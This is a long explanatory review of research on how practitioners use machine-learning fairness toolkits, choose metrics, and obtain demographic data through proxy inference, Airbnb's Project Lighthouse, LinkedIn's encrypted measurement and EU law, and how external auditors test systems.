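Classification may be reasonable here, since a school has to decide whether to offer each student tutoring. But a predicted grade shows how far behind a student is, while a classifier gives the same label to a student who is slightly behind and one who is failing badly. Switching to classification also requires choosing a cut-off, which affects every group's selection rate and error rates. Fairlearn now supports regression too, so a team can use it to measure disparities without converting the problem to classification.

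Most participants copied example code straight from the tutorials or documentation. Only one tried to think through what a particular metric or sensitive attribute would imply. Programmers often copy example code, but a fairness example contains decisions that may not suit the new case. In a lending example, the favourable prediction is that the applicant will repay, whereas in the tutoring task it is that the student will do badly, because that prediction brings them help. Someone who copied the lending code without changing the favourable label would calculate equal opportunity for the wrong students.

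The short sessions may have led participants to rush, and they had no colleagues or education specialists to consult, though several said they would want to. But they also said they would look for a quick solution in their ordinary work.

Deng and colleagues added an anonymous survey of practitioners. Of the 71 people who started it, 56 completed at least one section and 21 finished, so the number of answers varies by question. The table gives counts because some of the paper's percentages don't match them. For example, the paper gives 14 of 19 as 79% instead of 74%.

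| Survey topic | Answer | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to explore a toolkit | To learn fairness concepts and terms | 32 of 39 |
| | To learn the usual process for dealing with fairness | 27 of 39 |
| Organisation has a defined fairness process | Yes | 5 of 31 |
| | No | 15 of 31 |
| | Not sure | 11 of 31 |
| Organisation would give enough time and resources | Yes | 11 of 24 |
| | No | 10 of 24 |
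| Experts to involve in a fairness problem | Legal and regulatory | 21 of 27 |
| | Business domain | 20 of 27 |
| Would look for the fastest available solution | Agree | 14 of 24 |
| Reason for building or extending their own tool | Need to understand the detailed code | 14 of 19 |

Most respondents would use a toolkit partly to learn about fairness, and few had a company process to follow instead. These users are likely to treat the toolkit's examples as guidance on good practice, so toolkit developers have a strong reason to explain why each example uses its particular metric and groups.

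### Why removing the sensitive attribute does not make a model fair

Nine of the eleven participants in the tutoring study treated sex as a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive columns such as sex or address. (The participant numbers listed for the two groups are inconsistent for one person, probably because of a labelling error.) None of the seven considered whether another column might reveal the same information.

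Researchers call removing a sensitive attribute, such as sex, from the data "fairness through unawareness". It is appealing because a teacher who doesn't know a student's sex can't favour boys or girls. However, a model can often infer the missing attribute from other columns, such as race from American ZIP codes. Even when it can't, removing the column may change who benefits in ways the team didn't intend.

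In an invented example, a school district has 200 boys and 200 girls. Half of each group have missed 10 days of school, and the other half have missed 20. Among the girls, 30% of those with 10 absences and 50% of those with 20 will fail the year. Among the boys, the figures are 50% and 70%. The district offers tutoring to everyone whose predicted risk of failing is at least 50%.

A model that uses only the number of absences will predict a 40% risk for students with 10 and a 60% risk for students with 20. A model that also uses each student's sex can predict all four risks correctly.

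| | Boys tutored | Girls tutored | Boys at risk who get help | Girls at risk who get help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without sex | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 70 of 120 (58%) | 50 of 80 (63%) |
| Model with sex | 200 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 120 of 120 (100%) | 50 of 80 (63%) |

"At risk" here means students who would fail without help. The model without the column satisfies demographic parity, but it selects a girl with 20 absences for tutoring and not a boy with 10, although both have a 50% risk. Adding the column corrects this and brings help to 50 more boys who would otherwise fail. It also creates a large gap in selection rates and widens the gap in true positive rates from 4 percentage points to 38.

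Whether removing the sex column made the model fairer therefore depends on the metric. But if another column, such as membership of a boys' sports team, revealed every student's sex, a model without the sex column could give the results in the second row.

A company may still have good reasons to keep an attribute out of the model. The law may forbid its use, or people may object to a decision that depends on it. The team can then train the model without the attribute but keep it for the fairness assessment.

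### Deciding whom to compare

Participants in the tutoring study often drew on personal experience to choose sensitive attributes. A former teacher, for example, flagged the parents' jobs because teachers may judge the children of well-educated parents differently. Another participant pointed out that Swedish datasets seldom record race. Both observations are useful, but a team that relies on personal experience may miss groups that none of its members belong to or know well.

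Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, found this problem in company teams that were planning assessments of their own products. The study involved 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The researchers interviewed a manager from each team and then held two 90-minute workshops with each of seven teams. They adapted the workshop steps from *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021). Each team had to do the following:

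- define good performance and choose metrics for it
- choose the uses and settings to consider
- identify the people and groups most likely to get poor results
- find suitable data
- decide how to judge whether the system was behaving fairly

Teams wanted advice from people who belonged to the groups in question or had studied them. But their usual development process involved only customers and users, and many teams consulted users only for feedback on an existing system. So they relied on their own experiences and identities instead. A manager on a text-prediction team worried that the harms the team looked for might differ from the harms people experienced.

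Pressure to launch quickly made this worse. One product manager described having to support many languages and places at once, with no time to study any of them closely. The researchers encouraged teams to keep planning between the two workshops, which were two to six weeks apart, but none of the teams had discussed the workshop topics by the second one. Even volunteers with a researcher to guide them struggled to make time for the work.

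According to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, a development team knows its system's components, intended uses and existing performance measures better than outsiders do, but outsiders may have knowledge or perspectives that help them find disparities the team would overlook. Involving outsiders before release could help the team choose which groups to compare while it still has time to change the product.

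Practitioners had described similar difficulties in a larger study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019). The researchers interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were. One technical director said the relevant groups depend on the product. For software that marks essays, the most important distinction might be whether the writer is a native speaker, which a standard list of sensitive attributes would probably omit.

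Knowing which group gets poor results may not be enough to fix the problem. Customers of one image-captioning system complained that it recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major ones from others. A developer explained that the team could not easily add more pictures because nobody on it knew what all of these people looked like. In the survey, 51% of respondents said it was "very" or "extremely" accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release.

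Holstein and colleagues contacted teams whose products had attracted press coverage for unfairness, and relied on participants to recruit others. The people they reached may have been unusually motivated. If so, indifference alone doesn't explain the difficulties they reported, but they probably put in more effort than an average team. Most of the teams Madaio and colleagues studied worked on language products, so the findings may apply less well to a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan.

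### Choosing a metric

A few of the workshop teams already had a standard performance measure that they could calculate separately for each group. Speech-recognition teams, for example, commonly use the word error rate, the proportion of words a system gets wrong. Most teams had no such measure, and some distrusted the measures they normally used.

The text-prediction team usually judged its features by how often users accepted the suggested words. It realised that a difference in acceptance between groups would not necessarily indicate harm. People might accept fewer suggestions because the suggestions were bad or because they preferred to type. The team invented new measures of output quality and the severity of failures. Other teams also invented measures but could not agree whether to use them in the fairness assessment.

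In one fraud-detection team, the choice of metric exposed a conflict over what the system was for. The fraud specialists wanted a strict model, while the business side wanted a more lenient one that would not flag almost every client. The team's manager said that the customers, companies that ran money-transfer platforms, decided which metric was best. Nobody had consulted the people whose payments the system might wrongly flag.

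A lenient model could also have helped those people, because it would probably flag fewer innocent payments. But the negotiations had covered overall performance, not whether false alarms fell more heavily on one group. Once the discussion turned to fairness, the team could not choose a metric without going back to its stakeholders. A toolkit could have calculated each group's false positive rate, but the team and its stakeholders would still have had to decide how much weight to give the innocent senders.

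Some teams that Holstein and colleagues studied had searched the research literature and found no suitable metric. Much of that literature concerned allocation harms, while teams working on web search, chatbots and image captions worried about stereotypes and other undesirable associations. Among the survey respondents who were asked whether their team had fairness metrics to track its progress (about a quarter of the total), only 23% said this was a "very" or "extremely" accurate description.

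A web-search team found that image searches for "CEO" returned mostly white men, and it experimented with ways to change the results. In user studies, many people objected to the company "manipulating" what they saw, because they expected the results to show society as it is. Software can count the women and men in the results, but the right proportion depends on whether image search should reflect the present workforce or show a wider range of people.

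Many teams never reach the stage of choosing between fairness metrics. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* describes what some of them do instead, based on interviews in June and July 2024 with 22 people at one South American software company. The interviewees worked on four projects: sign-language translation, facial recognition, predictive models for the energy sector and a language-model product for education. Some changed the clothing or hand positions in images and watched how the system responded. Others generated artificial data to represent people missing from the original data.

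They mainly named accuracy, precision and recall (also called the true positive rate) as measures. These can reveal a disparity only if a team calculates them for each group. One participant warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced. The specialised tools they mentioned mostly generated or analysed data, and did not compare error rates between groups.

Lack of interest only partly explains this. Participants complained of tight deadlines, poor data on smaller groups and unclear metrics, and most of the main toolkits are designed for tables of data, not for sign-language video or generated text. The evidence is limited because all the participants worked for the same company, the interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes, and a language model made the first pass through the transcripts. The researchers compared a random 20% of the quotations it extracted with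 the originals.

The 26 interviews in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* covered more workplaces, with projects in 23 countries. The researchers left the word "fairness" out of their recruitment messages to avoid attracting only people interested in the subject. This makes the sample a useful contrast to Holstein and colleagues' motivated teams, although it included several academic researchers as well as company engineers.

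One participant said a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. The participant gave fuller answers after the interviewer explained fairness and gave an example of favouritism. In the last 14 interviews, every participant said they had no formal technique for promoting fairness, and some said they simply looked over the data. This may reveal that a group is missing, but it can't show how often the finished model makes mistakes about each group.

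Teams that have several metrics may choose the ones whose results they can use. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, participants who distrusted their metrics kept only a few that they could act on. Earlier research had described teams in the same position trying everything available. The study covered evaluation in general, and choosing metrics this way could be risky for fairness. A team might drop a metric because the team can't fix the disparity it shows, even though that disparity should affect whether the product is released.

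### What teams ask for

Many practitioners in Holstein and colleagues' study wanted help before and after a toolkit calculates a metric. The survey asked how useful various kinds of support would be. It showed some questions only to people for whom they were relevant, so each percentage in the middle column covers only the share of respondents given in the last column.

| Kind of support | "Very" or "extremely" useful | Share of respondents asked |
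|---|---|---|
| Checking fairness without individual demographic data | 70% | 69% |
| Reducing human bias in labelling and scoring | 69% | 79% |
| Sharing knowledge of likely problems between teams | 67% | 71% |
| Designing test data that can reveal problems | 66% | 70% |
| Identifying the relevant groups | 62% | 80% |
| Finding other examples of a known problem | 62% | 70% |
| Comparing ways to fix a known problem | 54% | 21% |
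| Communication between data collectors and model developers | 52% | 79% |

These figures are a weak guide to what people would adopt, because it is easy to say that a hypothetical tool would be useful. The interviews give better evidence, because participants described problems they had already faced. Many said their teams looked first to the training data when they wanted to improve fairness, whereas academic research had concentrated on algorithms that treat the data as fixed. Only 21% of survey respondents belonged to teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem. Of that group, 73% had tried collecting more data, the most common remedy.

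Teams can find it difficult to collect data efficiently. An engineer on an essay-marking product wanted more high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the team's data, but the team could not easily find them without first paying people to score all the essays. Another engineer complained that estimates of how much extra data a model needed were often wrong, and that each attempt could take two weeks.

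Some teams fixed a problem without changing the model. One image-captioning system often labelled female doctors as nurses. Carefully designed test data revealed the error, and the team traced it to an imbalance in the training data. They fixed it by replacing both "doctor" and "nurse" in the captions with "healthcare professional". The new label is less informative, but it stops the system from guessing a person's job based on gender. The mitigation algorithms in a typical toolkit would not have produced this solution, because it changes what the product is meant to tell its users.

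Practitioners working on chatbots and tutoring software also wanted to test the whole product over many interactions. A tutoring program, for instance, adjusts what it teaches after each answer, so a small difference between students could grow over a term. A toolkit that compares one column of predictions with one column of outcomes does not capture this process. One data scientist suggested testing such a product on simulated learners before release.

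### Whether toolkits make people think or tick boxes

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) looked for two possible effects of toolkits among 30 practitioners recruited between April and June 2022. A toolkit could prompt a team to look for disparities it had never considered, but it could also give the team a few reassuring numbers and an excuse to stop thinking.

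Ten participants with no practical experience of algorithmic fairness first described how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers then taught five to use Fairlearn and five to use AI Fairness 360, and gave all ten a similar task about predicting the use of medical services. The other 20 participants already knew one of the toolkits and worked only on the first task. The researchers supplied code snippets when participants asked to explore the data, so the study focused more on participants' reasoning than on their programming.

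Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers did not bring up fairness on their own. Afterwards they discussed unfair results, compared fairness metrics with one another and with accuracy, and considered ways to reduce the disparities. One said a quick check might turn up a problem they hadn't thought of. Experienced users valued toolkits for saving time and for helping them explain fairness to business colleagues. Another participant thought the main benefit was that the range of options made people realise how difficult fairness is.

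These benefits are substantial, especially since many practitioners in the later interviews had no method at all. But 12 of the 30 participants used the toolkits uncritically (6 of the 10 newcomers, 4 of the 9 with some experience and 2 of the 11 with the most). They calculated every available metric without considering what each one meant, then accepted the model if certain metrics reached a target that was often arbitrary.

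It is poor procedure for a team to calculate every metric in a toolkit without first deciding which errors matter most. Some metrics will nearly always look good and others bad, as in the COMPAS dispute, where the same score passed one fairness test and failed another. The team can then pick the results that favour release.

Some of the newcomers' improvement may have come from the tutorial they received and the long series of questions they answered about harm, rather than from the software. One newcomer credited the discussion more than the toolkit for a change of view. The study had no comparison group that did both tasks without a tutorial. Balayn and colleagues also found no evidence that toolkits improved or worsened how participants thought about questions of harm beyond unfair outputs, such as whether the hospital should use a model at all.

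How participants had learned about fairness seemed to matter more than which toolkit they used. About half of those who had learned about metrics mainly through code looked at every metric without considering what it meant. All ten who had learned through contact with researchers (seven) or work in interdisciplinary teams (three) judged their choices by how the model would be used. These groups are small, and people already interested in fairness may have sought out such contacts, but the pattern suggests that companies should teach toolkits through realistic cases and discussion.

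Misreading a toolkit's results matters more if the results influence people's decisions. In *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), twenty practitioners used toolkits to make important decisions in a simulated scenario. The toolkits strongly influenced those decisions, but the participants found much to improve in how the toolkits presented results. According to Deng and colleagues, the participants reviewed output the study's researchers had prepared, so the experiment tested how people read a toolkit's results, not whether they could produce them.

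Newer evidence suggests that users may not recognise their own misunderstandings. Verheyden and colleagues also asked the people who tried their hiring dashboard how well they felt they understood it. The correlation between their answers and their test scores was only 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. People who said they were already familiar with fairness metrics tended to feel more confident (a correlation of 0.51), but they did not score significantly better on the test (0.20).

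The participants could often find a problem without understanding the measurements. The researchers had built common biases into an artificial dataset of 10,000 job candidates. Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for the attribute they had chosen, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming the attribute, such as "gender", instead of the group. Participants who spent longer on the tasks did better. Neither test scores nor confidence predicted success, probably because the dashboard prominently displayed the worst-scoring groups.

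None of the 70 participants took part as a model builder, so the results may not apply to a data-science team. Balayn and colleagues' most experienced participants were the least likely to accept a toolkit uncritically, which suggests that experience does help. But the two studies measured different things. People can learn the names of fairness metrics without ever having to defend a choice between them, and defending such choices may be what improves judgement.

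Verheyden and colleagues suggest putting short questions into the software, such as whether the overall score would rise or fall if one group's result got worse. With any toolkit, a company could similarly ask the analyst to explain, before seeing the results, which people each metric covers and what difference would change the decision. Asking this would catch a reversed label or an arbitrary target more reliably than asking whether the analyst feels confident.

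None of these studies followed a product far enough to find out whether the finished version treats people better. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) identifies the choice of outcome as an unsolved problem for responsible AI tools, which include fairness toolkits. Researchers could measure changes in the AI system or the harm that people experience. Measuring harm is closer to the purpose of a toolkit, but it requires evidence from people outside the team, and possibly their help in deciding what counts as success.

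## Getting demographic data inside a company

Company teams often can't run a toolkit on their own model because they lack access to the sensitive attribute. Many companies never asked their customers for it. Others have it but aren't allowed to use it for testing, or keep it in a department whose data the model's developers can't access.

Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, most of them technology companies, about getting and using demographic data. Almost all said that access to the data was a significant barrier. Companies that gathered their own data nearly always knew people's gender and age. Few practitioners outside employment and healthcare had data on race, so most did not test for racial disparities. One said that people asked "Where's race?" whenever the team presented an assessment.

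Large companies also have gaps in their demographic data. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, those who volunteered it in a survey.

### Why companies don't have the data

Privacy rules were the most obvious obstacle in the interviews. Few participants thought European data protection law banned collecting race data outright, but their companies generally preferred to avoid the risk. Legal and privacy teams asked whether each new item of data was necessary, and it was hard to justify collecting data for a fairness test with an uncertain result.

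Laws against discrimination can also discourage testing. If a company finds a disparity and does not fix it, the finding may become evidence in a lawsuit. One manager described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing against the risk that the results would leak or come up in litigation. Companies also feared bad publicity, since a firm already in trouble over its use of data would look suspicious if it began asking customers for their race.

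Sometimes a company has demographic data that its developers can't access. At some US financial institutions, a compliance team with special access tests each finished model and sends it back if it finds discrimination. This makes it harder for developers to tailor a model to the test, but they also learn little about what went wrong. Companies that sell software to other businesses have a similar problem, because the data on the people affected usually belong to their customers.

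### Asking people

Asking people for their demographic data is the most direct way to get it, and it lets them describe themselves. The main drawback is that asking can harm the company's relationship with its users. When one social media team asked users whether they would share more demographic information to improve the diversity of search results, the users refused and wondered what the company would then hide from them.

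The most common problem with optional surveys is that few people answer them. A participant from the US financial industry said the response was so low that the company used the answers only to check data from other sources. The people who do answer may also differ from those who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, but Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected estimates got the direction of bias right but were unreliable about its size. LinkedIn would also have had to recalibrate the correction for every system it tested.

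Even complete demographic data needs careful interpretation. On one social media platform, a gender of "unknown" could mean that the user had declined to answer or had never filled in the field. A product manager in hiring complained that the official US categories, six for race and two for gender, did not work for many people.

### Using existing records

Healthcare organisations often record demographic details for treatment, so their fairness teams can reuse them with little extra effort. Andrus and colleagues describe a model that predicted worse sepsis outcomes for patients who spoke English as a second language. The team traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language material about sepsis.

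Records made for another purpose tend to lack some demographic data. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) examined 7,166 requests for a health insurer's approval before treatment. The researchers used demographic details only where the clinical documents stated them. Most cases gave the patient's sex and age, but race and socioeconomic status were often missing because clinicians rarely write them in such requests. Any comparison by race therefore covers only the patients whose clinicians mentioned it.

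Some teams use a related data field as a rough proxy for a demographic one, such as a customer's subscription tier for social class. These practitioners treated a large gap as a reason to investigate, not as a measurement of the disparity.

### Inferring race from surname and address

Proxy inference estimates a missing attribute from data the company already has. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses public census tables. One table gives the racial breakdown of people with each common surname. Another gives the share of each racial group's national population that lives in each area. For two groups, A and B, the formula is:

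P(A | surname, area) = P(A | surname) × P(area | A) / [P(A | surname) × P(area | A) + P(B | surname) × P(area | B)]

Suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 70% to group B. A person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.2% of everyone in A and 0.05% of everyone in B.

- For A: 0.30 × 0.002 = 0.00060
- For B: 0.70 × 0.0005 = 0.00035
- Chance of A: 0.00060 / (0.00060 + 0.00035) = 63%

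The address raises the chance of A from 30% to 63% because members of A are four times as likely as members of B to live in that neighbourhood. Most of its residents may still belong to B. For example, if the country has one million people in A and ten million in B, the neighbourhood could have 2,000 residents from A and 5,000 from B.

The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably false. If members of A with this surname mostly live elsewhere, for example, 63% is too high. The method also depends on detailed census data, so a company can't simply apply it in another country.

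LinkedIn compared the estimates from several versions of the method with members' own survey answers. Adding first names did not meaningfully improve the estimates. Leaving out the address slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups. Only 6% of members had answered the survey, so the method may perform differently on everyone else.

Inferring demographic data costs little, but many people object to a company guessing their race. In an interview with Andrus and colleagues, one practitioner in hiring said their organisation would be "deeply opposed" to it. Another interviewee was unsure whether companies would have to disclose inferred data to people who asked for a copy of their records.

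### How inferred groups distort a disparity

Toolkits generally expect one group label per person, so a team may assign everyone to their most likely group. The person in the example would then count fully as a member of A, despite a 37% chance of belonging to B. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) showed that errors in these assignments can greatly exaggerate a disparity, because they may be related to the decision the team is testing.

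In the simplest example, a lender serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poorer one has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points.

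An analyst who knows only people's addresses would label everyone in the richer neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poorer one as disadvantaged. The apparent approval rates would be 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. The 30 disadvantaged applicants who were approved would be counted as advantaged.

Chen and colleagues proposed using the probabilities as weights instead. Each person in the richer neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of an advantaged person and 0.3 of a disadvantaged one. In Fairlearn, a team can do this by entering each person once per group and supplying the probabilities as sample weights. The table shows the results of both methods for this lender and two others. The third lender is the same as the second, except that the two groups' approval rates are swapped.

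| Lender's approval rates | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer area: everyone. Poorer area: nobody | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Richer area: 70% of advantaged, 80% of disadvantaged. Poorer area: 20% and 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Richer area: 80% of advantaged, 70% of disadvantaged. Poorer area: 30% and 20% | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

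Weighting correctly estimates the gap in approval rates between groups when neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group. If the lender favours advantaged applicants over disadvantaged applicants in the same neighbourhood, a company that uses weighting will underestimate the gap, because weighting divides each neighbourhood's approvals between the groups in proportion to their numbers.

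The researchers also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included applicants' self-reported race. They estimated race from location alone. Assigning people to a group overstated the disparities between white applicants and black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. The true gap does not always lie between the two estimates, however. For the lender with a true gap of 10 points, both are too high.

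A stricter cut-off does not solve the problem. When the researchers assigned applicants to a group only if the probability was above 90%, 63% of them had no group, compared with 6.5% at a cut-off of 50%. The overstatement also tended to grow as the cut-off rose.

These errors matter outside research. Chen and colleagues report that a US regulator used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a major car-loan company, and that critics argued the method had overestimated the disparity.

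### Labelling photographs at Airbnb

People can also label the sensitive attribute by looking at photographs. This method is best suited to cases where the suspected discrimination depends on appearance. An Airbnb host who rejects a guest because of race is reacting to the race the host perceives, which may differ from how the guest identifies.

Airbnb began Project Lighthouse in 2020 to measure such differences in the United States. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, describe the procedure:

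1. Airbnb counts how often hosts accepted and rejected each guest. It coarsens or removes unusual records until at least k guests share every combination that remains, a condition called k-anonymity. A guest with 11 acceptances and one rejection, for instance, might otherwise be easy to identify.
2. It sends encrypted photographs and first names to an outside partner, which labels each guest's perceived race. The encryption prevents Airbnb from later linking the labels back to named guests.
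3. It alters some labels so that every set of matching records contains at least p different values for race. Otherwise, if all the guests in a set had the same label, an intruder could learn a guest's race without knowing which record was theirs.
4. Its anti-discrimination team calculates acceptance rates from the anonymised records.

The anonymisation makes small changes harder to detect. In simulations, the smallest effect the team could reliably find grew by up to 20%. Compensating for a 20% increase would normally take about 44% more data, which a platform of Airbnb's size can collect but a small company may not be able to. The company also needs a trusted partner and considerable security work. Basu and colleagues say this standard is not meant for every company. The labels can also be wrong, since the partner's staff may not perceive a guest the way a host would.

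Airbnb's Project Lighthouse has produced usable results. Fortune (2022) reported that in a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) reported 2023 rates of 94.8% and 96.2%, so the gap fell from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. The relative gap in failed bookings shrank less, with guests perceived as Black failing to book about 1.46 times as often as guests perceived as white in 2021 and 1.37 times as often in 2023. Airbnb credits changes that the project informed, but success rates rose for every group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

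### Measuring on encrypted data at LinkedIn

LinkedIn's system lets two teams at the company calculate a disparity without either seeing all the data. A responsible-AI team estimates the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic groups, using BISG and the voluntary survey. This team randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers so that nobody can be sure what a particular member said. The product team holds the model's scores and outcomes.

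The two teams encrypt their member identifiers so that they can match records without revealing names. The product team also encrypts its results with a method that allows encrypted values to be added together and multiplied by known numbers. The responsible-AI team can therefore weight the results by the race probabilities without reading the results. The product team decrypts only the totals for each group, and the system deletes the individual records.

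Osoba and colleagues tested two live systems. In one that ranks members, they found no sign that Black, Hispanic and Native American members, taken together, were ranked unfairly in the top six places. In one that recommends items, they found no statistically significant difference in quality between the six groups. However, every group scored below 80% of the average for the full test data, probably because the test left out members abroad and in some US states. The results may not hold for those members.

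The encryption does not make the race estimates more accurate. In a test on artificial data, the encrypted calculation matched the correct answers to within 0.0003. But the researchers had made race unrelated to the outcomes, so the test checked the arithmetic and not the bias that weighting can introduce when a system treats people with similar names and addresses differently by race. The system was also expensive to build. Testing software that runs across two parties cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable single-party program.

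### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and some other attributes as "special categories" of personal data. Companies may not process this data without an exception, such as the person's explicit consent. Sex and age are not special categories, which helps explain why companies have data on them more often. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that these restrictions undermine fairness methods that assume complete data.

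Another exception covers laws that serve a substantial public interest. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act used it to let providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, process special-category data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, replaced that paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original paragraph was due to apply.

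Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and extends to systems and models that are not high-risk. For these newcomers, the possible bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. In every case the processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
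- The company limits re-use of the data and applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls that the company documents.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

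The ban on access by other parties could make Project Lighthouse difficult to copy under this permission, because Airbnb relies on an outside partner. A system that stays inside one company, like LinkedIn's, seems more compatible with the ban. Article 4a also doesn't make people answer a survey or oblige the newly included organisations to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

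The limits respond to concern about broader access. In January 2026, according to National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended allowing such processing only where strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. A separate proposal would amend the GDPR, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that the proposal still had to go through the legislative process.

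Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the Act bans AI systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race but exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, such as images. A company may therefore be able to label a test set of photographs by race, but data protection law still applies to the photographs and the labels.

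US rules on collecting demographic data have differed by industry, and even by type of loan. When Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018, companies offering credit cards and car loans had to show that they did not discriminate by race but generally could not require applicants to state their race. They could ask applicants to volunteer it, but only for compliance checks. But mortgage lenders had to collect demographic data, participants told Andrus and colleagues. Researchers can therefore check proxy methods on mortgage records, while a car-loan company may have to rely on a proxy.

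Employers had more data. Practitioners in hiring described using the gender and race categories from the federal EEO-1 form to apply the "80% rule", a rule of thumb that compares groups' selection rates to spot possible discrimination. If an employer hires 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.70, below the 0.80 threshold, and the employer should investigate.

### The risk to the people in the data

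A dataset that records race could help someone target the people it is supposed to protect. Osoba and colleagues warn that someone may identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results, that the company may start using the data for something else, and that users may lose trust. These risks grow as the company holds more data and keeps it longer. Some practitioners Andrus and colleagues interviewed doubted that their own employers would use such data only for fairness work.

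The main reply to concerns about collecting demographic data is that, without it, a company can't see many of the disparities that harm the people it describes. Airbnb could not have measured its 2.7-point gap without some information on race. A company can also reduce the danger by choosing a less revealing method. Basu and colleagues point out that anyone who wanted to target a few Airbnb guests by race could look at their profile photographs, so Airbnb's system focuses on preventing targeting at scale. LinkedIn goes further by never storing race probabilities on disk.

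These replies address theft and misuse better than inaction. Critics of collecting racial data during the COVID-19 pandemic argued that, without a commitment to reduce health inequalities, people could use the figures to blame disadvantaged communities, which encryption can't prevent. Andrus and colleagues conclude that simply making collection easier would be a mistake, and recommend that companies first set a clear goal and give the relevant teams the power to pursue it. Some of their interviewees also wanted the people whose data is collected to help decide how companies use it and to receive at least a summary of the results.

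A company can apply that advice before it collects anything by asking which decision a measured disparity might change. If nobody can say, the people in the data would bear the risk with little prospect of benefit. If a team is ready to act, it can often start with data on sex and age, which it probably already has, and use the least intrusive method that is adequate for its question about race.

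## How independent researchers test systems and get data

A fairness toolkit needs three columns of data (predictions, ground truth and the sensitive attribute). An external auditor may start with none of them, whereas a company has its own model and a record of the model's decisions even if it doesn't know its customers' race. How auditors get these data determines which fairness metrics they can calculate.

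### What auditors use

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues studied which tools AI auditors have, which they use and what they still need. They held 27 interviews with 35 internal and external auditors and tool builders at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and civil-society groups. They also collected 390 tools, including checklists and statements of principle as well as software.

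| Stage of an audit | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harms to investigate | 43 | AI Incident Database |
| Setting standards | 184 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Getting data through channels the system's operator controls | 12 | Airbnb's Project Lighthouse |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | Selenium, which automates a web browser |
| Measuring performance | 116 | Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 |
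| Campaigning for change | 13 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |
| Communicating results | 2 | Google's FACETS |

These counts come from the paper's text and fit its percentages. A summary table in the paper gives slightly higher numbers for most stages. The counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages.

There were many evaluation tools, and 27 of the 116 tools for measuring performance dealt with fairness. But difficulty getting data was among the interviewees' most frequent complaints. One civil-society auditor said, "I wish I had something to force people to give ..."

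Auditors often adapted existing tools or built their own. One journalist almost always had to write custom programs to collect data from websites, and they broke constantly. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to combine them. The researchers found no tools designed for this work. They recruited interviewees mainly through their own contacts and searched for tools in English, so auditors outside North America and Europe may have different problems.

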